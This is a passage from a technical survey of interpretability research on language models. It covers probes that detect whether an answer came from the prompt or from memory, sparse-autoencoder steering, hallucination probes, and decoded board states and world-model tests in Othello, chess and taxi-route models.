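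The residual stream in layers 20 to 30 of Llama3-8B was also more skewed when the model followed the passage than when it answered from memory, meaning that a few entries held more of the total magnitude. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length, but the first is far more skewed. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern with three measures and in both Llama models, but not in the outputs of the attention or MLP components, and they did not establish what causes it.

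However, skewness is not specific to the source of the answer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the last hidden states are also more concentrated when the prompt conflicts with memory than when it agrees, and interprets this as a response to unfamiliar input. The two results may have the same cause. If models mostly follow the passage when it conflicts with memory, most of the conflicting prompts in that comparison were also ones where the model answered from the passage.

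Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, created conflicts with single statements instead of edited passages. They built their prompts from ParaRel, a collection of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. In each prompt, they stated a false object that contradicted the model's memory, then asked about the same subject and relation. They labeled the answer "context" if the model repeated the false object and "memory" if it gave the remembered one, and discarded all other answers. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, measured a macro-F1 of 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.75 for Mistral-7B and 0.76 for Qwen2.5-7B, using the best layer of these probes.

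Brink and colleagues object that such experiments mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolves a contradiction. A probe trained only on conflicts may not work when the prompt and memory agree, and the answer can't be used to check the probe in those cases because both sources give the same one.

### Training a source probe without conflicts

Brink and colleagues' alternative, AttriWiki, creates examples in which the model has only one source available. The procedure has five steps:

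1. The researchers sample 20,000 Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4o-mini selects up to three names from each passage, such as King Henry III in a passage about the Battle of Evesham.
2. They test whether the target model knows each name, using a direct question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and the passage cut off just before the name. A single correct answer counts as knowing it.
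3. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o-mini deletes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If the model does not know the name, it stays visible, and GPT-4o-mini deletes a different one so that the deletion does not give away the label.
4. GPT-4o-mini adds a cue of the form "The [description] is called", and the target model completes it.
5. The researchers store the activations from every layer at the first generated token and at the last token of the name, and train probes to tell memory from context.

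This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of the same three models. No Wikipedia article appeared in both the training and test data.

The main probe is linear but does not read a single layer. It first forms a weighted average of the activations from all L layers,

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L,

where the weights α add up to 1 and the probe learns them during training. It then applies logistic regression to h̄. At the last token of the name, its macro-F1 was between 0.94 and 0.96, and an MLP version reached 0.96 at best. At the first generated token, the linear probe scored 0.91 to 0.92, compared with about 0.84 for a probe on the final layer alone. Text-only classifiers, one using word counts and the other using embeddings from the language model DeBERTa, scored only 0.648 to 0.675.

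The wording of the passages therefore reveals little about the labels. But a careful reader could label most examples by checking whether the passage contains the name that the cue asks for, without knowing anything about the target model. The two text-only classifiers are probably too weak to make this comparison, so their results don't rule out that the probe relies on it.

### Source, familiarity or repetition

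AttriWiki's main weakness comes from its third step, which makes every memory example about a name the model has learned and every context example about one it hasn't. The probe may therefore detect whether the name is familiar, regardless of where the answer came from.

A model's activations seem to differ between text it saw in training and text it didn't. Yu and colleagues gave nine models Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which were probably in the training data, and passages from after January 2018, which they treated as unseen. They compared each model's activations with and without the passage, and a classifier using the differences separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based only on the probability of the text reached 0.55 to 0.60. Yu and colleagues stress that this does not establish whether the model used the prompt or its memory. The passages also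 differ in date, so the classifier may partly detect newer subject matter, and the signal collapsed on another benchmark, MIMIR.

Repetition is another possible cue. When the answer comes from the passage, the model repeats a name it has just read, whereas in the memory examples GPT-4o-mini has deleted that name. The probe reads the first generated token, not the last prompt token, so the model has already begun its answer and the probe could detect that the word occurred earlier.

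Brink and colleagues' first transfer test cannot separate these explanations. Without retraining, the linear probe was 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and WebQuestions. SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer, and the researchers removed every question that the model could answer without it, so all the remaining answers were labeled as coming from context. WebQuestions supplies no passage, so all its answers were labeled as coming from memory. A probe that detected only familiarity or repetition would therefore assign much the same labels as one that detected the actual source.

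Their other tests are more informative:

| Test | Probe's result | If it detects familiarity | If it detects repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, irrelevant passage | 92% labelled memory | Memory | Memory |
| Known fact, passage gives the answer | 87% labelled context | Memory | Context |
| Answer appears in an unrelated passage | 72% accuracy | Memory | Context |
| Statement contradicts memory | Macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 | Memory | Correct source |

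The second row is strong evidence that the probe does not rely on familiarity alone, since the model knew these facts and the probe still usually chose "context". Brink and colleagues conclude that models prefer the passage when either source could supply the answer. They may be right, but there is no independent evidence of which source the model used for these answers, and a probe that detects repetition would give the same result.

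The third row, the decoy test, checks whether the probes rely on repetition. The passage contains the right answer word for word but in an unrelated context, so a probe that relies on repetition should wrongly label the answer "context". The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72% and the MLP's to 54%, close to guessing. The MLP apparently relied heavily on repetition, and the linear probe only partly. Brink and colleagues did not check that every decoy passage was irrelevant, so some of the linear probe's apparent errors may have been correct.

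In the last row, the probe is tested on the ParaRel prompts. It outperformed the probe by Tighidet and colleagues on all three models, by 4 to 13 points, although its training data contained no conflicts. The model has a remembered answer to every question and every prompt contains a planted one, so a distinction between known and unknown facts cannot explain the result, and the probe probably detects more than familiarity.

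It does not remove the problem, though. Memory varies in strength, and a model is presumably less likely to repeat a false statement when its memory of the fact is strong. A probe that measures memory strength could then predict the source fairly accurately. Repetition also identifies the source perfectly here, since only answers from the context repeat the planted word. The probe's score is lower than the 0.91 to 0.92 it reached on AttriWiki, and the results depend on the subject. Most of the test questions are about geography, where the probe does well. On questions about companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers, it reached only 0.37 for Mistral-7B, and for Qwen2.5-7B it did worse than the older probe (0.63 against 0.76).

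The tests suggest that the linear probe captures something about an answer's source beyond familiarity and repetition, but its score of 0.96 overstates how well it does so. A stricter experiment would vary only which source the model uses, with facts that the model knows equally well and passages that all mention the answer. This is hard to arrange without a conflict between the passage and the model's memory.

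Brink and colleagues also examined whether answers are more often wrong when the probe detects a different source from the one required. When the model knew the fact and the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe attributed to the passage were up to 70% more likely to be wrong. When the model needed the passage, answers attributed to memory were about 30% more likely to be wrong. The larger figure is not very surprising, since an answer copied from an irrelevant passage is almost certain to be wrong. Many errors also occurred when the source was appropriate.

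### Does the model use the source signal?

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested in *Context or Knowledge* whether a model uses information about the source of its answer when asked where the answer came from. For example, a model may answer "Paris" both after a document stating that Paris is the capital of France and after a sentence about snow. It reports the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second.

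After the model had answered but before asking it about the source, the researchers edited the key-value cache, which stores the vectors that attention heads read from earlier tokens. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache changed none of the models' reports of the source in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Swapping the part for the question and answer between two runs with identical wording changed all of them. The reports therefore depended on a state that formed while the model was answering rather than on a fresh reading of the document.

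Afendulev and colleagues also fitted steering directions from the difference between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents. Applying them while the model answered changed which source it followed, though less reliably than it changed the later reports. But a supporting document both puts the answer in the prompt and makes the model likely to use it, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not establish which of these the signal represents.

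### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

The companion paper by Zhao and colleagues tries to control the choice of source directly. Their method, SpARE, uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. This can help because a single entry of an activation usually contributes to many unrelated properties, so changing it has side effects. An SAE first computes a list of feature values z from the activation h, then uses them to reconstruct h:

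z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c), and h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, the constants b and c, and the directions f so that the reconstruction is accurate and most feature values are zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero feature stands for one recognisable property. For Llama3-8B, the SAE turns an activation with 4,096 entries into 131,072 features.

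To find features related to whether the model answered from the prompt or from memory, Zhao and colleagues ran it on prompts that conflicted with its memory and recorded the features at the last prompt token. They calculated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, between each feature's value and the source the model used. They kept the highest-ranking features and divided them into a context group and a memory group, depending on whether a feature's average value was higher when the model answered from the prompt or from memory. In Gemma2-9B, this selected fewer than 0.05% of the features in the six layers they edited. About 128 recorded activations were enough for the method to work well.

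To steer the model towards memory, SpARE reduces the context features and increases the memory features. The amount to subtract for each context feature is min(z, m), where z is its current value and m is its average value in context answers. The amount to add for each memory feature is max(m − z, 0), where m is its average value in memory answers. SpARE multiplies these amounts by the features' directions, scales the total by a strength α, and adds the result to the original activation. If a context feature has the value 3 and an average of 2, and a memory feature has the value 0.5 and an average of 2, the amounts are 2 to subtract and 1.5 to add. With α = 2, the setting for Llama3-8B, the edit subtracts 4 units of the context direction, which is more than the 3 that were present, and adds 3 units of the memory direction.

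Zhao and colleagues edited layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B at the last prompt token. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the intended one. "Mean difference" is ordinary steering with the difference between the two groups' average activations, and "Examples" means the prompt contained worked examples of following the intended source.

| Dataset and intended source | No steering | Mean difference | Examples | SpARE |
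|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, memory | 26.6 | 37.9 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| NQ-Swap, passage | 42.7 | 51.9 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Macnoise, memory | 19.0 | 26.2 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| Macnoise, passage | 69.4 | 73.0 | 51.8 | 92.2 |

SpARE had the best result in every row, but its lead over worked examples is small in three of the four. Its effect shows that the edited features influence the choice of source. Steering towards memory is less effective than steering towards the passage, which agrees with *To Copy or Not to Copy: Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall* (2026).

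The features probably do more than select a source. When Zhao and colleagues removed the context features without adding memory features, the model gave neither the passage's answer nor the remembered one. If the context features only controlled the choice, the model should have answered from memory. Adding memory features without removing context features also worked worse than no steering. The selected features may therefore carry part of the information the model needs to answer at all.

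Steering the model towards memory at layer 15 also made the original conflict probe immediately less accurate, while steering towards the passage made the probe more accurate. Whether a conflict exists and which source the model uses are different properties, but their signals overlap in the model. The conflict probe may even be partly detecting that the model is favouring the passage.

Other studies suggest that neither SpARE's choice of layers nor its sparse autoencoder is essential. *REAL* (2025) used SpARE's editing method in Llama3-8B and found that layers 5, 11 and 12 were useful as well as layers 13 to 16. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose between context and prior knowledge. They found that, after this training, a single direction in one layer controlled how much the model relied on context.

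### Recalling something does not make it true

Even a perfect source probe would not show whether an answer from memory is correct. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training data. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It can also lead the model to say, falsely, that he was born there.

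Cheang and colleagues collected 12,293 answers from each of two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and divided the wrong ones into two groups. They blocked attention from the tokens naming the subject and measured how much the model's next-word prediction changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as an associated hallucination, meaning it depended on something the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise, they called it unassociated, as when a model names a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about.

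Probes on LLaMA-3-8B distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on which internal signal they used, but managed only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated hallucinations. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, at 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.57 to 0.63 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

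Part of this result follows from how they sorted the errors, because they selected associated hallucinations for relying on the subject as much as correct answers do. But they also corrupted the activations of the subject tokens and the last token, which they had not used for sorting, and correct answers and associated hallucinations again responded alike. The probes still did somewhat better than chance, so the activations may contain a weak signal of truth. This weak performance is compatible with Laubrock's nearly perfect probes for statements about cities, because those probes classified statements supplied in the prompt, which a model can compare with a fact it has stored. An associated hallucination is the model's own answer, and may occur because the right fact is missing or weaker than the association.

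These errors tend to concern well-known subjects. Associated hallucinations made up 14% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. A source probe could correctly attribute such an answer to memory, and a user who took that as a sign of reliability would be misled.

Laraspata and colleagues found that conflict probes did not work on hallucinations and hallucination probes did not work on conflicts. This also suggests that the signals differ, but it is weaker evidence. Their hallucination probe on Falcon-7B's output scores had an AUROC of only 0.66 on its own task, so the drop to 0.52 on knowledge conflicts is small. The test of conflict probes on hallucinations used Llama3-8B's activations as it processed other models' false answers, which may differ from its activations when it produces its own.

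## Board positions inside models trained on game records

The labels in the experiments on documents and memory are hard to check because researchers have to infer what a model remembers and which source it used. In a board game, a short program can work out the exact position from the list of moves, even though the list never describes that position. Researchers can train a model on such lists alone and then test whether a probe can recover the board from its activations.

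A board position is an example of a world state, the facts that hold at one moment in a game or a described situation. In the story about the missing keys, the world state includes where the keys are now. Papers on board games often call a decoded position a "world model", although a full world model also includes the rules by which one state changes into the next. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million chess games, uses the same property of games to check exactly whether a model has kept track of the position.

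The early experiments appeared between October 2022 and March 2024 and used models with 25 to 50 million parameters, far fewer than current assistants have. These models were trained only on game records, so everything they learned about the board came from lists of moves.

### From a list of moves to a board

Othello uses an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Black and white take turns adding a disc of their colour. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no legal move passes.

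Suppose rows A to H run from top to bottom and columns 1 to 8 from left to right. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. If black opens with C5, the discs on C5 and E5 trap the white disc on D5, which turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6. If white plays C6, the discs on C6 and E4 trap the disc on D5 along a diagonal, which turns white again. The record of these moves contains only "C5 C6". It does not show that the disc on D5 changed colour twice, or who made each move.

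Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million records of Othello games, as described in *Emergent World Representations*. A program had generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so they contained no strategy. The model had eight layers, activations with 512 entries and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It was trained only to predict the next move. Because the moves were random, the best it could do was spread probability over all the legal ones, so its predictions show which moves it treats as legal.

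In games it had not seen, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test whether the model had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained a copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on unseen games was 0.02%. Another copy, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

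Judging Othello-GPT only by its top prediction slightly overstates how well it follows the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the model assigns to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Probing the 64 squares

Li and colleagues ran the model on game records, stored its activations after each move, and used a program to compute the true position. For each of the 64 squares, they trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty. They did this at every layer, first with linear probes and then with MLP probes. The table shows the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong at layer 7.

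| Probe | Untrained model | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 |
| Non-linear | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time, and even probes on an untrained model did much better than that. Linear probes were hardly more accurate on the trained model than on the untrained one, and their error stayed above 20% at every layer. Non-linear probes recovered almost the entire board from the trained model.

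A non-linear probe can learn a task by itself, as Hewitt and Liang's experiment with random tags showed. The untrained model is a useful control, since the same MLP gained very little from it. But the control is incomplete, because training might have led the model to store its list of past moves in a more convenient form, from which the MLP could have worked out some of the colour changes itself. Li and colleagues also split individual positions at random into training and validation data, so positions from the same game could appear in both. That probably made little difference, because similar probes later reached 98.7% accuracy on a separate set of games.

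### Editing the board inside the model

To find out whether the model uses the decoded board, Li and colleagues changed it and observed the predicted moves. They picked a square and a new state for it, for example white instead of black. They then kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation x until the probe reported the new board:

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's loss for the new board and α sets the size of each step. They made this change at the last token, starting at layer 4, and repeated it at every later layer. A single edit was not enough, because the next layer tended to restore the original state from information that the edit had not touched.

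In the opening above, white can play C4, C6 or E6 after black's C5. If the disc on D5 were white instead of black, white's legal moves would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. A successful edit of D5 should therefore remove C6 from the model's predictions and add B5, D3 and F5. No legal game can produce this board, since black's move to C5 always turns D5 black, so the model cannot have learned the legal moves from examples of it.

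Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. For each edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors per board on reachable positions and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same legal moves.

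This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. If the probe had worked out the board from a stored list of moves, it would give no obvious way to make the model follow the rules on a different board. However, gradient descent is a powerful search method, and it may reach the desired output by changing the activation in ways that do not occur in normal use.

The same edits can show which squares affect a prediction. Li and colleagues changed each occupied square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if that model also predicts good moves.

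### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was non-linear "in an essential way". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (September 2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe works almost perfectly on the same model if it labels each square as mine, yours or empty rather than black, white or empty. "Mine" refers to the player about to move.

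| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels suit the task better because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules. The legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour.

The disc on D5 illustrates why this makes a linear probe for colour fail. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and 0 if white is.

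| About to move | Disc on D5 | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | 0 | 1 | White |
| White | Mine | 1 | 0 | White |
| White | Yours | 0 | 0 | Black |

The disc is white when exactly one of m and t is 1 (an exclusive-or). A linear probe that reads these two features computes a score am + bt + c, which should be positive for white and negative for black. The two white rows require b + c > 0 and a + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. The two black rows require a + b + c < 0 and c < 0, which add up to a + b + 2c < 0. These two results contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. An MLP can compute an exclusive-or with its hidden layer, which explains why the non-linear probes succeeded.

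The color label for D5 changes from white to black after the opening move C5, then back to white after C6. Its other label stays "yours" throughout, because at each point the disc belongs to the opponent of the player about to move.

The argument applies only if ownership and turn are the features available to the probe. If the model also stored colour as a separate direction, a linear probe would find it, so the low accuracy of the colour probes suggests that the model does not store colour this way.

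Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. The first linear probes failed because they labelled the Othello pieces as black or white, which seems the natural way to describe the board. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even when the model represents the relevant facts in a simple form. This could also explain weak results elsewhere, such as the poor performance of probes on hallucinations about familiar subjects, although no one has yet found better labels for those.

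The linear probes also made editing much simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 for the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors. Because these edits don't use gradient descent, they remove most of the doubt about whether the original method found an unnatural way to change the output.

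Nanda and colleagues traced parts of the board representation to particular components. Some attention heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move, while others attend only to the opponent's moves. Empty squares are the easiest to identify, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads, before that layer's MLP. Another linear probe identified the discs that had just changed colour, with an F1 score of up to 97%. Late in the game, however, the model often computes the correct legal moves before it has computed the full board. This is one of several findings that cast doubt on whether the decoded board drives the model's moves.

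### Further tests of the linear board

A probe can be right about many squares without tracking colour changes, since most of the board is empty early on and some discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured this with a baseline that receives a summary of the moves showing which player placed each disc, but never computes which discs change colour afterwards. With the black and white labels, the baseline was correct on about 80% of squares, compared with 74% for the linear colour probe. That probe therefore gave no evidence that the model tracks colour changes.

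With the relative labels, the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. Most of this gap must come from discs that changed owner after being placed, and tracking those changes is the difficult part of computing the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the linear probe has found the only copy of the board. The study trained linear probes on layer 5, which reached 99.4% accuracy. It then removed the probe directions for each square from the activations and trained new probes, which reached 33%, or chance for three labels. This rules out another copy that a linear probe could read, but the test did not look for non-linear ones.

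The 64 probes also turn out to have a common structure. They contain 192 directions, one for each combination of square and label, and ordinary training treats these as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has to build them from shared parts. It learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each label, and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for a given square and label is

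score = rᵀBf.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Two dimensions were enough for the labels, one separating empty from occupied squares and the other the two players. Edits based on the shared parts brought errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. The model therefore seems to represent every square in much the same way, which would be unlikely if each probe had found its own unrelated cue.

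Models can encode more than the current position. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that distinguish legal from illegal moves and tell apart three kinds of illegal move: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves made out of turn. They also tried to detect illegal moves without labels by measuring how far the activation shifts from one move to the next, but this method had an AUROC of only about 0.68. They did not test whether the model uses either signal.

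Most of these results come from a single trained network, but there is similar evidence from others. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work in models trained on variants of Othello with different rules, though somewhat less accurately when one model has learned several variants. In March 2025, Yuan and Søgaard re-tested the hypothesis on several language models. They matched the models' features to places on the board without using labelled pairs, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the features of different models were very similar. This makes it unlikely that the original result depended on one network or on supervised probes. But the matching mainly shows that the models had learned how the squares are arranged, which is less than knowing what is on each square at a given moment.

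### Where an edit works

The layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily a good place to change the model's behaviour. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained Othello models with one to eight layers for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (October 2023). In the eight-layer model, the accuracy of linear probes with relative labels rose from 90.8% at layer 1 to 99.5% at layer 6 and stayed there.

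Each intervention started from a position with two possible next moves, which lead to different boards. While the model processed the second move, its activation at one layer was altered so that the probe would read the board produced by the first. If the model uses the board at that layer, its predictions should resemble those it makes after the first move. On average across 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probes were as accurate there as in any other layer.

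A likely explanation is that the middle layers have already used the board to compute predictions by then. A probe can still read the board because nothing removes it from the residual stream, but little computation remains that a change to the board could affect.

The smallest model shows even more clearly that a probe can decode a signal the model does not causally use. With one layer and one attention head, it predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could recover much of the board from one-layer models, but editing that board did not change their moves as expected. This makes sense because only the final prediction step follows the first layer, so a one-layer model has no later layer in which to work out legal moves from a finished board. It must find most of them in some other way. A model with four layers and one attention head already behaved much like the eight-layer model.

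### Chess and the skill of the players

Probes recovered the board less well from the Othello model trained on championship games than from the one trained on random games, which are unusually clean data. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (March 2024), Karvonen tested whether this was because humans had played the championship games or just because there were too few of them. Karvonen trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the main Othello championship collection. The models read ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time.

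The models made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a random sample differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the models were not just repeating games they had trained on.

A chess square has 13 possible states, because it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. Karvonen trained one set of 64 linear probes on positions where white moves next and another on positions where black moves next. This is another solution to the exclusive-or problem, because within each set a piece's colour always shows whether it belongs to the player about to move. The best probes correctly identified the state of 99.1% of squares in the 8-layer model and 99.6% in the 16-layer model, compared with about 75% in untrained models.

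That 75% is inflated because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty. The difference is larger for individual pieces. In the 16-layer model, the F1 score for the opponent's bishops was 0.996, compared with 0.48 in its untrained copy. A model can therefore learn to track the board from human games, and the amount of data may explain the weaker Othello result. The experiment cannot confirm that explanation, because the game, notation and probes also differed.

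To test whether the models use the board, Karvonen found the piece a model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the residual stream, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece.

| 16-layer model | Legal on the original board | Legal without the piece |
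|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% could partly be explained by an edit that only made the model less likely to move the chosen piece, since this would also produce more legal moves on the altered board. The fall from 99.9% to 85.4% on the original board is harder to explain this way. It occurs when the model moves another piece onto the square that is now supposedly empty, so the edit must also have changed how the model treats that square. Heat maps of the decoded board show that the edits also blurred the positions of other pieces.

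As in Othello, interventions worked best in the middle layers. In the 8-layer model, editing the best single layer succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the first layer and 42.5% for the last.

Human games, unlike random ones, also contain information about the players' skill. Karvonen trained linear probes to distinguish players with an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe on the 16-layer model was 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% for an untrained copy. The model is never given the ratings, and the moves do not determine them with certainty, as they do the board. Estimating skill still helps predict the next move, because strong and weak players choose different moves. Without a baseline that classifies the move lists directly, it is unclear how much of this accuracy requires the model's own processing.

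Karvonen also tested whether the skill signal affects play. Karvonen subtracted the model's average activation in 2,000 games by weak players from its average in 2,000 games by strong players, then added the resulting skill vector to the model's activations while it played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. From the normal starting position, the 16-layer model's win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector instead reduced the win rate to 11.9%.

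The effect was much larger when each game began with 20 random moves. The model won 16.7% of these games without the vector and 43.2% with it. Karvonen suggests that the random moves look like those of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. The model could therefore play better from these positions than its ordinary output showed.

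## Whether the decoded board guides the model's moves

Editing the decoded board changed the moves of Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess models roughly as expected, so these models seem to use the board to predict moves. The edits do not establish the stronger conclusion that people often draw from such results, that a model trained only on lists of moves has learned how the game works. A model can use a correct board and still apply the wrong rules to it.

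### Decodable, used and sound

The weakest claim about a board position is that it can be decoded from the model, and a stronger one is that the model uses it. The strongest is that the states and rules the model has learned form a sound world model. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves at least one legal continuation.

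A single illegal move shows that a model is unsound, but chess is too large for any practical amount of testing to prove that a model is sound. Soundness does not require the model to consider every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity chose this definition partly because learning to produce all the valid sequences and no others is impossible in general from examples alone, while learning to produce only valid ones is possible in theory. Soundness also depends only on the model's behaviour, so a sound model might have no decodable board.

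A simplified version of Connect Four from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, shows how the claims can come apart. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns. They may choose any column that is not full, and they continue until the whole grid is full. The state is simply the number of discs in each column. Suppose the grid has three rows, and consider three imaginary models whose activations all contain the seven numbers:

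| What the model does with the numbers | Can a probe read them? | Do edits change its moves? | Are its moves always legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them and picks any column at random | Yes | No | No |
| Avoids full columns, except column 7 | Yes | Yes, except in column 7 | No |
| Avoids all full columns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe would be 100% accurate on all three. The model with the faulty rule would also pass most editing tests. If column 4 is full and a researcher changes its number from three to two, the model starts treating the column as a legal move, as predicted. But it will eventually drop a disc into column 7 when that column is full.

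Checking only whether single moves are legal can make a model with no information about the board look almost perfect. Vafa and colleagues point out that if the grid has 1,000 rows, a column picked at random is guaranteed to be legal in more than 99% of states, because columns are hardly ever full.

Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence of another. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) presents its matching of features to the board as considerably stronger support for the hypothesis than earlier work provided, but this matching doesn't show how the models choose their moves.

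### Different histories, same state

Vafa and colleagues based their tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which dates from the 1950s and concerns finite automata. These are systems with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the smallest automaton that describes a system, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is valid after only one of them, though it may be many steps long.

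This gives two tests of a model. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history, counting a step as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. The model failed if any continuation contained a step that it did not allow after the other history. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and compares the continuations that are valid after only one of them with those that the model allows after only one.

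The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers turned each ride into a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The underlying map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

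| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Same state treated alike | Real differences found | Reported differences that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

Next-move accuracy did not reveal the failures because most of them appear only several turns later. When Vafa and colleagues limited the compression test to a single turn, the random-walk model scored 100% instead of 50%. The probe did not reveal them because it tests only whether the current intersection can be read from the activation. The activation also contains other traces of the route, and the model's predictions may depend on those. The probe can therefore decode the same intersection correctly from two activations that lead to different predictions.

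The two shortest-route models may have scored low partly for another reason. A model trained on efficient routes may give a legal turn a probability below 1% because the turn is a detour, even if the street is on the model's map. But the random-walk model's training did not favor efficient routes, and it still failed half the compression tests.

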